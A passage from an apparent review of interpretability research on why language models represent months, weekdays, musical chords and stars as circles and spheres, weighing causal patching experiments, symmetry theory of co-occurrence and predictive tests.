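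Neighbour averaging does not easily explain all of these shapes. When David and Fomin described a family tree of arbitrary words, the words' activations clustered by generation, with parents and children farthest apart. Each parent appeared next to its children in the description, so averaging should have drawn them together.

The researchers also replaced one day's activation with another's, and the large models answered with the day that followed the replacement in the new order. This shows that the activation identifies a day and that the model applies the stated order to it. But a model that looked up the day in the list would give the same answer, so the swap does not show that the model calculates with the ring.

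## Does the model calculate with the circle of months?

A small network trained on modular addition finds each sum by rotating around its circles. If a language model arranges the months in a circle for the same purpose, it should rotate around that circle to answer questions such as "What month is five months after November?" The circle could instead result only from how often words occur together, in which case the model may find the answer some other way.

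Even if the model calculates with the circle, why the circle formed is still an open question. But if the model does calendar arithmetic elsewhere, the need to do that arithmetic is a poor explanation for the circle.

### Replacing the starting day

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

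The researchers then changed the starting day inside the model. To turn Monday into Friday, for example, they edited the activation at the word "Monday" in three steps:

1. They took the five strongest principal components of the activations at that word and fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its place on an ideal circle.
2. They replaced Monday's position on the circle with Friday's.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.

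The last step removes other information about the starting day from this activation. If the model now answers "Sunday" to "Two days from Monday", it must have taken the starting day from the two circle coordinates.

In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as effectively as inserting the whole activation from a real prompt about Friday. It usually worked better than inserting only the five components from that prompt, but this second comparison is biased towards the circle. Inserting only the five components left the rest of Monday's activation in place, where it could still influence the answer.

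On the edited weekday prompts, at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.58 higher on average than the original answer. A gap of that size makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original. The edit stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last word of the prompt.

Engels and colleagues also repeated the test with the plane they had found using a sparse autoencoder trained on general text. The score difference at layer 8 was still 2.01. The model therefore seems to use much the same circle for calendar prompts as for ordinary text, rather than one reserved for arithmetic.

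The researchers also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle to test how the model uses it. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle, not its distance from the centre. Gupta and colleagues later found a compatible pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the regions in which small changes had little effect extended outwards from each weekday like spokes.

But the model could read a day from its angle without rotating it. A model with a table of all 49 answers could use the angle to find the right row, and it would respond to these edits in the same way. There is also little sign that the model uses the arcs between days. When Gupta and colleagues moved "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day in prompts that asked for a time, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle, which separated "early"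 from "late", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

### Adding months as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces how Llama 3.1 8B does the addition. The researchers used questions about months, weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums such as "6+8=". For each type of question, they searched for small subspaces that held the starting value, the interval or the answer. They tested each subspace by swapping its contents between two prompts and checking whether the answer changed as expected. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

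At the last token, the researchers could swap the starting value and the interval with more than 95% success just before the MLP in layer 18, the part of the layer that processes each token's activation separately. Just after the MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer now succeeded every time. This is strong evidence that layer 18 combines the two inputs. It also did this for ordinary addition.

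The researchers then swapped activations between the two kinds of question. When they moved the activations in the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. These transfers worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

In the reverse transfer, the researchers moved the contents from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model tended to answer 14, because August is month 8 and 8 + 6 = 14. It sometimes answered 114, perhaps because calendar questions never need a hundreds digit. Counting both kinds of answer, more than 60% of transfers gave the expected number, and none made the model more likely to answer with a month. Even when the model had got the calendar question wrong, the transfer often produced the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after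 October".

### Two ways to get from November to April

Suppose a model has to find the month five months after November. On a circle of twelve months, each month is 30 degrees from the next. If January is at 30 degrees, November is at 330. Adding five months means rotating by 150 degrees, which gives 480. Subtracting a full turn leaves 120 degrees, the position of April.

A model that uses ordinary addition instead converts November to 11, adds 5 to get 16, and then converts 16 to April. It can still use circles for the addition, but they are the circles of the number helix, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or more numbers. The following idealised angles show how the two methods differ:

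| Circle repeats every | 11 | 5 | Their sum, 16 | For comparison, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 330° | 150° | 120° | 120° |
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 0° | 72° | 288° |
| 10 | 36° | 180° | 216° | 144° |
| 20 | 198° | 90° | 288° | 72° |

On the month circle, 3 and 15 are the same point, March, so a model that only rotated around the circle could not tell them apart afterwards. But the transfers from months to sums produced different numbers for pairs like this, so Llama must have kept the full sum at layer 18.

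The researchers also traced the calculation to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that write strongly into the subspace for the answers to ordinary sums. These include all 16 neurons that do the same for months. The 28 neurons form groups that each compute the sum on a circle with one period. One neuron with a period of 10 responded similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", and again to 16:00, although neither clocks nor calendars repeat every ten steps.

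Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the same MLP reduced it only to 86%. On the month questions, switching off just the two neurons that track odd and even sums moved probability from the right month to its neighbours.

The researchers also trained probes to read the base-10 circles from ordinary sums, then used them to change the sum inside calendar questions. The answers changed to the months, weekdays or hours that matched the new sum, but the researchers had to make the inserted signal ten times as strong as the original. This suggests that these circles do not fully control the answer.

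### Weaker evidence against rotation

The model's mistakes fit the base-10 account, but they are weaker evidence than the transfers. With intervals of up to 24 months, Llama 3.1 answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when it was larger. A rotation would treat the step from December to January like any other. But questions that cross the end of the year also tend to have longer intervals, and longer intervals may be harder for other reasons. The closely related Llama 3 8B made only one mistake on Engels and colleagues' 144 month prompts, although 78 of them cross the end of the year.

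The researchers also looked for a circle of answers at the last token. They could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. This agrees with the other results, but they searched only the five strongest principal components. Engels and colleagues had already found that an answer circle can be hidden in those components. In layer 25 of Mistral, the weekday answers formed a clear circle only after Engels and colleagues subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day and the interval separately.

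### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28, where the answers form a circle. Steering along the circle changed the model's answers more smoothly than steering straight across it. To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the answer probabilities the model produces without steering. For weekdays and months, these probabilities also form a loop, because the days or months next to the right answer get most of the remaining probability.

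The researchers then calculated how far the edited outputs strayed from this second curve, averaged over the whole path. Lower values mean more natural outputs:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight across |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards from the outputs, choosing a natural sequence of answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it, without constraining the search to follow the activation curve. For months, the resulting path matched that curve with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight line.

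These results show that a position on the late circle strongly affects the model's answer. But layer 28 comes ten layers after the addition, so the results can't tell us how the model calculated that answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled the outputs directly and did not manipulate intermediate steps of the calculation.

The advantage of the curved path also does not show where the curve came from, a question that Wurgaft and colleagues did not study. Letters and ages show the same advantage, although neither forms a cycle. Grids of arbitrary words that the model learns from a single prompt show it too. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested artificial data on surfaces with adjustable curvature. When the curvature was high, straight-line steering failed because it pushed points off the surface, while a method that followed the bend remained stable. A curved path can therefore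 work better whether the curve comes from word counts, a task or a prompt.

### A circle before and after the sum

The findings are compatible if the model uses the circle before and after the addition rather than during it. At the word "August", Llama 3.1 represents the starting month on a circle. By layer 18, it represents the answer at the last token as an ordinary number. A circle of months appears at that token a few layers later, as the model prepares to output a word.

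In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Shifting the activation at the starting month towards another month affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Shifting the activation at the last token towards another answer worked mainly in the final third. Weekday and clock questions gave the same pattern. These edits used the full difference between the average activations, so they show where information about the month matters, but not whether the circle carries it.

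Engels and colleagues described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That now seems too strong for Llama 3.1, where the circle supplies an input to the sum but the addition happens elsewhere. However, Engels and colleagues ran their experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and nobody has repeated the base-10 tests on Mistral. Those tests also covered only questions that count forwards, and a model might handle "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September?" differently.

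These results favour text statistics over calendar arithmetic as the origin of the circle. The circle appears at the input and near the output, where the model handles months as words and where we would expect co-occurrence to shape it. GPT-2 also supports this explanation, because it has the circles even though it cannot do the arithmetic.

Arithmetic could still play a part in the later circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* does not explain how the model converts 16 to April, the step that requires wrapping around the year. A circle with twelve positions would be a convenient way to do this, because 4 and 16 land on the same point. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training could help test whether arithmetic plays a part. If the later circle appears before the model can answer questions that cross the end of the year, then success at those questions cannot have produced it.

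## Does the symmetry explanation hold for chords and stars?

The derivation for the months requires items arranged in a ring, so that the distance between two items has an obvious meaning. Many families of concepts have no such order. For example, the 24 major and minor chords of Western music come in two kinds, and the stars cover a sphere. Storan and colleagues therefore derive the shape of an embedding from symmetry, a more general notion than distance. The simplest case of their theory is the month circle that Karkada and colleagues derived.

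### From distance to symmetry

Moving every month forward by the same number of places leaves the table of month counts almost unchanged, and these shifts form a group. Storan and colleagues allow any group of rearrangements, and assume that

M*_{gx, gy} = M*_{xy}

for every rearrangement g and every pair of words x and y. In other words, two words co-occur as much after the rearrangement as before it.

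Suppose that, for each pair of words, exactly one rearrangement takes the first to the second, as with the months. We can then pick a starting word and label every word with the rearrangement that takes the starting word to it. The co-occurrence of the words labelled g and h depends only on g⁻¹h, so we can write it as C(g⁻¹h). For the months, g⁻¹h is the number of months from the first word to the second.

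The eigenvectors of such a table come from irreducible representations, the same matrices that appear in networks trained on group operations. There the group was the task, whereas here it describes a regularity in the data. Let ρ(g) be the matrix for g in one irreducible representation, and let u be a fixed vector. If each word g gets the value ρ(g)u, multiplying by the table gives

Σ_h C(g⁻¹h) ρ(h)u = ρ(g) [Σ_k C(k) ρ(k)] u

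where h = gk. The matrix in square brackets is the same for every word. If u is one of its eigenvectors, the result is the original pattern multiplied by a constant λ. Each entry of ρ(g)u is therefore an eigenvector of the table.

Theorem 4.1 states the result for any finite group. Up to a rotation, the principal coordinates of word g are

√(λd/n) · ρ(g)_as

where n is the number of words, d is the size of the matrix, and a and s pick out a row and a column. The group determines the possible patterns, and the counts determine λ, which sets the size of each pattern and whether the embedding keeps it. For the months, this gives the sines and cosines of the earlier derivation.

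Storan and colleagues use the test that gave 87% for the months to measure how well real counts obey a symmetry. They average the entries of M* that the symmetry would make equal, and R² is the share of the variance that these averages explain. Part of this score doesn't depend on how the words are labelled, because the entries for each word's co-occurrence with itself are always averaged together. The score should therefore be compared with the scores for randomly relabelled words.

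### The symmetry of chords

Crans, Fiore and Satyendra (2007), in *Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups*, explain the relevant symmetry by numbering the twelve notes of the octave from 0 for C to 11 for B, as on a clock. Neighbouring notes are a semitone apart. A major triad consists of a root note and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it, so C major is {0, 4, 7}. In a minor triad, the middle note is only 3 semitones above the root. Two kinds of operation turn triads into triads:

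- Transposition adds a number to every note. Adding 2 turns C major into D major.
- Inversion subtracts every note from a number. Subtracting from 0 turns {0, 4, 7} into {0, 8, 5}, which is F minor. Musicians also call a chord inverted when its lowest note is not the root, but that is a different meaning.

The 12 transpositions and 12 inversions make 24 operations, and for any two triads, exactly one of these operations turns the first into the second. Theorem 4.1 therefore applies if the counts have this symmetry.

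Under transposition symmetry, C major and G major must co-occur as often as D major and A major. Inversion turns C major and G major into F minor and B♭ minor, so it also requires minor chords to co-occur with one another just as major chords do. It adds no requirement for pairs of one major and one minor chord. Adding inversion reduces the number of free values in the table from 26 to 19, because the seven possible intervals between minor chords no longer need their own values.

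Storan and colleagues tested this on 371 chorales by Johann Sebastian Bach, which contain about 24,000 chords, 78% of them major or minor triads. They counted two chords as co-occurring if they were within three places of each other. Then they compared several assumptions about which entries should be equal:

| Assumption | Free values | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
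| One ring of alternating major and minor chords | 13 | 0.699 |
| Each major chord treated as identical to its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| Neo-Riemannian operations | 19 | 0.442 |
| Closest equivalent of "distance only" | 9 | 0.435 |

Adding inversion barely lowers the score, so minor chords in the chorales co-occur with one another much as major chords do. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords scored close to 0.822.

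The neo-Riemannian operations are a useful comparison because they form a group with the same abstract structure and leave the same number of free values. Each basic operation changes one note of a triad, turning C major into C minor, E minor or A minor. Applying two of them in succession turns C major into F major and A minor into E minor. Under this symmetry, C major and A minor, which share two notes, would therefore have to co-occur as much as F major and E minor, which share none. The poor fit shows that a group of 24 operations doesn't achieve a high R² just because it is flexible.

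The last row of the table matters more for the theory. For the months, symmetry meant the same thing as co-occurrence depending only on distance. Storan and colleagues argue that the natural equivalent of distance-dependence for a general group is stricter than symmetry. For chords, it would require C major to co-occur as often with E♭ minor, with which it shares no notes, as with A minor. The chorales clearly violate this condition. The symmetry therefore carries over from months to chords, but the strict form of the claim that co-occurrence depends only on distance does not.

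### Why fifths are neighbours

For this group, the important irreducible representations are five sets of 2 × 2 matrices, one for each frequency h from 1 to 5. For each set, the predicted positions of the twelve major chords lie on a circle, and transposing a chord by one semitone rotates it by 30h degrees. The minor chords lie on a second circle with the same centre and radius, displaced by an angle that depends on the counts.

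In the chorales, the strongest frequency is 5, so one semitone is a turn of 150 degrees. The following table shows where this puts some of the major chords, compared with frequency 1:

| Chord | Semitones above C | Angle at frequency 1 | Angle at frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0° | 0° |
| C♯ | 1 | 30° | 150° |
| D | 2 | 60° | 300° |
| F | 5 | 150° | 30° |
| F♯ | 6 | 180° | 180° |
| G | 7 | 210° | 330° |

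At frequency 5, the neighbours of C are F and G. G is seven semitones above C, an interval called a fifth, and C is a fifth above F. Moving up by fifths from C reaches all twelve chords before returning to C. This ordering is the circle of fifths, which music theorists have long used to describe which keys and chords are closely related.

Frequency 5 is strongest because chords a fifth apart often co-occur. They share a note and follow each other in many standard endings, while C major and C♯ major share no notes. As in the invented weekday example, the slowest wave is strongest only if adjacent items co-occur most. Co-occurrence between chords a fifth apart is weighted by cos 30° ≈ 0.87 in the eigenvalue for frequency 5, but by −0.87 in the eigenvalue for frequency 1. For chords a semitone apart, the signs are reversed. Symmetry therefore explains why the chords form circles, but their order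 around those circles depends on which chords composers tend to use together.

After one rotation to align the predicted positions with the actual embedding, the average cosine between them on the leading circle was 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chord names. The next two planes, with frequencies 2 and 3, scored 0.94 and 0.80. These high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Storan and colleagues calculated the embedding directly from the eigenvectors of M*. Once the table is nearly symmetric, the theorem guarantees something close to these circles, so the evidence about music is mainly the R² of 0.822.

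They also ran a test that could have shown the symmetry to be false. They averaged the counts from one half of the chorales according to the symmetry and used the result to predict the embedding of the other half. With only 12 chorales, this reached a cosine of 0.892, while predictions from the raw counts required about 50 chorales to do as well. With all the training chorales, the raw counts were slightly better. The symmetry is therefore approximate, but close enough that imposing it removes more noise than information when there is little data.

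### The circle of fifths in other music

Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues had already seen the circle of fifths in *Chord Embeddings* (2021). They trained word2vec on the chord names in about 89,000 songs from a guitar website, and a plot of the vectors showed the circle for both major and minor chords. The algorithm received only the names, not the notes. Pairs of names for the same sound, such as C♯ and D♭, were often close together, but the sharps were consistently to the left of the flats. We would expect this if the vectors reflect how people use the names.

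A stronger test of the theory is to change the symmetry of the data and see whether the geometry changes with it. Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026), in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, did this for another purpose, the study of musical tension. They trained word2vec-style embeddings on chords from Beethoven's piano sonatas and from Beatles songs. In a second version of each collection, they included every passage in all twelve transpositions, which makes the counts exactly symmetric under transposition. They then measured the rank correlation between distances in the embedding and distances on an ideal circle of fifths:

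| Music | Chords | Original | All transpositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | Major | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Beethoven | Minor | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Beatles | Major | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Beatles | Minor | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The circle became more regular in all four cases, as the theory predicts. Transposing everything also provides more examples of each chord and makes all roots equally common, so the added symmetry may not be the only cause. The researchers trained for more rounds on the original collections to make the total amount of training similar, but the extra rounds did not add variety.

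They also shuffled the Beethoven chords. Shuffling within each passage preserved the order of the circle of fifths and mostly kept chords from the same key together. Shuffling across the whole collection largely destroyed the grouping by key. Broad tonal structure therefore depends mainly on which chords share a passage, as it must if co-occurrence explains it.

Storan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ChordBERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden chords. *Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections* (He, Smirnov and Li, 2026) used the model to study changes in musical style. Storan's group ran it on the chorales and averaged its activations for each triad. In layer 3, the two leading components formed the interlocking circles of major and minor chords. The average cosine was 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled names.

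This result shows that the pattern can appear in a network outside the theorem's scope, but Storan and colleagues did not predict it from the model's training data. They estimated the kernel from the Gram matrix of the same activations, and they chose layer 3 because frequency 5 was strong in its leading components. The comparison tests whether the activations have the symmetric form, but not whether co-occurrence caused it.

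### A sphere in the activations

Astronomers describe an object's direction in the sky by its position on an imaginary sphere around the Earth. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "on star charts X sits beside", and recorded the activation at the last token.

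They then trained a linear probe to predict each object's position from the activations of the other 187, using only the eight strongest principal components. In six of the seven models, the probe worked well in some layers. At best, it explained 65 to 85% of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the probe usually located an object to within a constellation or two.

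Such a probe could also work on a flat star chart. But a flat chart has to cut the sky somewhere, which puts neighbouring objects on opposite edges. Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared distances between activations with distances on a sphere and on a flat chart. The coordinate that jumps at the cut made no positive contribution, so the leading components contain a sphere. They also found no consistent sign of the stars' distances from the Earth.

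The sphere depended heavily on the prompt. With general sentences, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", it almost disappeared from the top eight components. The researchers had also chosen the sentences partly by how well they worked. When asked for an object's coordinates, the models that can reason before answering placed most stars and other objects within 1 degree of their true positions, so they must be able to obtain positions far more precisely than the probe could read them from the sphere.

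### Spherical harmonics

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere, and Storan and colleagues offer an answer. The symmetry here consists of all rotations of the sky. Unlike in the chord case, many rotations take one star to another, because we can follow any such rotation with a spin about the second star. Storan and colleagues therefore prove a separate, general result for points moved around by any compact group, including finite groups and the rotations of a sphere.

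For the sphere, the symmetry means that the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them, so we can write it as a function C(t) of the cosine t of that angle. The eigenvectors are then spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of Fourier modes on a sphere. They come in degrees ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 2ℓ + 1 functions in each:

- The three functions of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z of a point on the sphere, so plotting them gives a sphere.
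- The five functions of degree 2 include xy and x² − y². They have the same value at opposite points, just as the twice-a-year wave does for January and July.

According to Theorem 4.2, an object at point p has the coordinates √c_ℓ · Y_ℓ^m(p), where Y_ℓ^m is the m-th function of degree ℓ and

c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt

with t running from −1 to 1. P_ℓ is a Legendre polynomial, a standard function that equals t for degree 1 and (3t² − 1)/2 for degree 2. An invented kernel, C(t) = exp(3t − 3), shows what this implies. It is 1 for an object with itself, 0.67 at 30 degrees and 0.05 at 90 degrees.

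| Degree | Number of functions | c_ℓ relative to degree 1 | Share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 4 | 9 | 0.06 | 7% |

The sphere comes first, but most of the variance lies in the higher degrees. To produce only a sphere, the kernel would have to be linear in t.

Storan and colleagues looked for the higher degrees in Berdnikov and Liokumovich's published activations. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the first four components matched degree 1 best, followed by components of degree 2 and then degree 3. The first group had four components instead of three because one direction mainly separates stars from constellations. After alignment, the average cosine was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 after they shuffled the objects' positions. Five of the seven models had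 the degrees in roughly the predicted order. Mixtral 8x22B was borderline, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had no clear order.

The higher harmonics are the best evidence in this part of the work, because the sphere was already known and Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported nothing beyond it. But Storan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the representation is not a sphere. The higher harmonics bend the surface through additional dimensions, much as the twice-a-year wave bends the loop of months. Each point of the sky still has its own place on the surface, and neighbouring points stay close together.

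### Looking for the sphere in books

Nobody outside Mistral has the training text of Mistral Large 2, so Storan and colleagues used the Gram matrix of its activations in place of M*. The angle between two objects explained 49% of the variance in this matrix. This figure describes the activations, not the training text. If the activations' dot products depend mostly on angle, spherical harmonics follow mathematically, whatever causes that dependence.

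To connect the shape to text, the researchers examined 24 old public-domain astronomy books and kept the four in which M* had a significant positive correlation with the cosine of the angle between objects. These four books contained 131,000 tokens in total and mentioned 39 objects often enough to include. Embeddings made from them formed a rough sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions.

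This selection favours the result because the cosine of the angle between two objects is the dot product of their x, y and z coordinates, so choosing books by this correlation means choosing those with a strong degree-1 pattern. The shuffled comparison doesn't correct for this, because the researchers shuffled the positions after choosing the books. A fairer comparison would repeat the selection from all 24 books after each shuffle.

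The selection can't have created the whole effect, though. About one of the 24 books should pass a 5% threshold by chance, and four did, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less. So some star guides do mention objects together when they are close in the sky, but 0.55 probably overstates how well such books reproduce the sphere. Degree 2 is a better test because the selection did not directly favour it. The cosine for degree 2 was 0.39, only just above the shuffles' 95th percentile of 0.35.

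Storan and colleagues attribute the weak sphere to the small amount of text. They simulated counts in which co-occurrence depended exactly on angle, and found that a collection of this size would typically score between 0.27 and 0.56. Matching the model's 0.92 would take 32 to 64 times as much text, or roughly 4 to 8 million tokens. A large model's training data could easily include that much text about stargazing. The simulation assumes the theory is right, so it shows that the weak result is compatible with the theory but doesn't add evidence for it.

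The same selection test showed no relation between co-occurrence and angle (a correlation of 0.01) in text8, the Wikipedia extract that produced the month circle. Storan and colleagues conclude that the type of text matters more than the amount, since text8 is 130 times as long as the four guides. But text8 mentions the sky objects only 792 times, compared with about 1,190 times in the guides, and many of these mentions have nothing to do with the sky, because names such as "Peacock" and "Mimosa" have other meanings. A much larger collection of general text might still contain the pattern.

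As with "May", a language model has to use context to tell the star Peacock from the bird. The theorem does not cover that step, so ambiguous names are also a problem for the theory. The need for context could be one reason the sphere is clear only when the prompt mentions the sky.

The prompts could also explain the geometry. Each one has the model predict what lies near an object, and the activation at the last token helps it do so. Stars that are close together share many neighbours, so the model should give similar answers for them. Their activations would then be similar even if the model worked out the answers from coordinates and had never seen the stars' names together. Similarity would depend on the angle between stars, and the same harmonics would appear. For chords, the co-occurrence counts are available and have the required symmetry. To test the symmetry explanation for stars,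 someone would have to measure co-occurrence in an open model's training text and check whether it predicts that model's sphere.

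## Can one say in advance which concepts will be curved?

The statistical theory can predict a shape for any set of words whose co-occurrence counts are available, before anyone looks at the model. It sometimes predicts that a cyclic concept will not form a circle. It is much less clear how often these predictions are correct, because most of the evidence comes from concepts that researchers chose for their striking shapes.

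### From counts to a forecast

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the words and give each one a coordinate, such as its place in the calendar.
2. Count co-occurrences in a large body of text and compute M*.
3. Average the entries that the proposed symmetry would make equal, and record how much of the variance these averages explain. Then repeat this with the words' positions shuffled.
4. Take the Fourier transform of the averaged kernel. This gives an eigenvalue λ_k for each frequency k, and the n words should lie on a circle of radius √(2λ_k/n). In the simple theory with one vector per word, a negative eigenvalue means that the circle is missing.
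5. Compare the size of the circles with other sources of variance among the same words.
6. Measure how well the model's vectors match the predicted positions, and compare this with the match after shuffling the words' names.

For the months in text8, the eigenvalues give a radius of about 0.56 for the once-a-year circle and 0.37 for the twice-a-year circle.

Sampling noise is another source of variance. To estimate it, Storan and colleagues cut text8 into 40 segments, then drew 40 segments at random with replacement and recalculated the eigenvalues 300 times. They also measured how much of each eigenvector belongs to a single frequency. The shares were between 86% and 99% for the four leading eigenvectors of the months, while a random direction would average about 17%. In a language model, other properties of the words can be stronger than the concept itself, as the number of tokens was for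 the US states in Gemma.

The choice of coordinate can decide whether a forecast succeeds. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes trained to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces reached 99%. A failed forecast may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong coordinate. But if researchers can change the coordinate after seeing the result, almost no failure will count against the theory.

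The counts among the chosen words may also be too low or misleading. Karkada and colleagues recovered the month circle after deleting every month-month entry, so a forecast based on those entries alone would have missed it. For rare words, it is safer to compute an embedding with a limited number of dimensions from the whole vocabulary and take the predicted Gram matrix from that.

### Perfect symmetry without a circle

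Suppose seven words each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.3 with every other word. The table of these values has translation symmetry, because each entry depends only on distance. After centring, however, all six remaining eigenvalues equal 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The words form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of an equilateral triangle, in which every pair is the same distance apart.

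No circle stands out in this figure. Projecting the seven points onto one plane gives a heptagon in calendar order, but other planes give equally good heptagons for each of the other 359 possible circular orders. In a principal component plot of real data, noise would determine the plane. A researcher could also fit a probe to the seven average vectors for any order, so a good fit would not be evidence for that order unless it held on new data.

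Real weekdays are unlikely to be perfectly symmetric either, because people write about weekends differently. To see the effect, take the earlier invented weekday kernel, with values of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at distances of 0 to 3, and add 1 to the four entries that involve only Saturday and Sunday. The following table compares four invented cases:

| Kernel | Variance explained by the symmetry | Three largest eigenvalues | Leading shape |
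|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with distance | 100% | 1.35, 1.35, 0.54 | Circle in calendar order |
| Flat | 100% | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | None |
| Falls with distance, plus weekend | 72% | 2.58, 1.35, 0.73 | Stretched loop in calendar order |
| Flat, plus weekend | 64% | 2.13, 0.70, 0.70 | Weekend separate, no order among the other days |

The loop in the third case is about 38% longer in one direction than in the other. Saturday and Sunday are 32 degrees apart as seen from its centre, while Sunday and Monday are 91 degrees apart. The days still appear in calendar order, even though the symmetry explains less of the variance than for the flat kernel.

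Comparing the symmetry score with scores from shuffled data reveals both flat cases, because in them every relabelling of the days gives the same score. When the kernel falls with distance, no relabelling scores higher than calendar order, but counting the days in twos or threes scores equally high because it involves the same set of shifts. Only the Fourier transform shows which of the three orders belongs to the largest circle.

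A useful prediction must therefore include the gap between the leading eigenvalues and the rest. If the gap is small compared with the sampling noise, the theory does not predict a stable shape.

### What the other explanations forecast

The other explanations require different information in advance, and each could fail in a different way:

| Explanation | What must be true | Forecast | Evidence against it |
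|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of the task | Training rewards solving a problem that wraps around | Circles, in an order set by the operation | The network solves the problem well without circles |
| Economy | Features are correlated, and dimensions or weights are limited | The shape fades as the limits relax | The shape stays the same at every width and weight penalty |
| Structure of the prompt | The prompt repeats which items are neighbours | A map of those neighbours, even for unrelated words | The map does not appear, or appears without the neighbour pairs |

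A model may not have to learn a cyclic task even when the concept is cyclic. Llama 3.1 answers questions about months and hours by ordinary addition, so the task gives no clear basis for predicting whether the representation will be curved at the step that does the adding. Even a task that does wrap around need not favour calendar order, and one cannot predict from economy alone which items will be neighbours.

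### Cyclic concepts that may not form circles

Compass points are a promising test because the theory could predict that their strongest pattern is not a circle. For four words in a ring, the circle has two eigenvalues equal to C(0) − C(2), and the pattern that alternates around the ring has the eigenvalue C(0) − 2C(1) + C(2). The circle is stronger only if adjacent words co-occur more than opposite ones, but writers may well mention "north" with "south" more often than with "east". If the kernel were 1 for a word with itself, 0.3 for adjacent directions and 0.6 for opposite ones, the circle's eigenvalues would be 0.4 and the alternating pattern's would be 1.0. The first component would then put north and south at one end and east and west at the other.

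The same formula applies to the seasons, where "summer" and "winter" often appear as a pair. The seasons have a further problem, because four words can form only three different circles once we ignore rotations and reflections. Even a perfect match would therefore occur by chance one time in three:

| Words in the ring | Example | Possible circular orders | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
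| 4 | Seasons | 3 | 33% |
| 7 | Weekdays | 360 | 0.3% |
| 8 | Compass points, including north-east and so on | 2,520 | 0.04% |
| 12 | Months, signs of the zodiac | 19,958,400 | 0.000005% |

The zodiac has enough signs, twelve, for a strong test, but their order in the sky may not be the main influence on the co-occurrence counts. If texts usually list all twelve together, the kernel could be nearly flat. Astrologers also assign each sign to one of four elements, and signs that share an element are four places apart. If signs at that distance co-occurred more often by an amount δ, the eigenvalue of the wave with three cycles would rise by 2δ and that of the slowest wave would fall by δ. If δ were large enough, the signs would group by element instead of forming a single ring in order.

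Clock hours raise the same problem as "May". The numeral in "3 o'clock" is also an ordinary number, so a count of every "3" would mostly measure uses that have nothing to do with time. A fair forecast would count only the occurrences that refer to a time, and the test would need prompts that make clear the numeral is an hour.

A missing circle would count against the statistical theory only if the theory had predicted one from the counts. If compass points had no leading circle, and their counts showed strong pairing of opposites, the result would support the theory. It would contradict only the simpler idea that models represent every cyclic concept as a circle.

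### Colours and emotions

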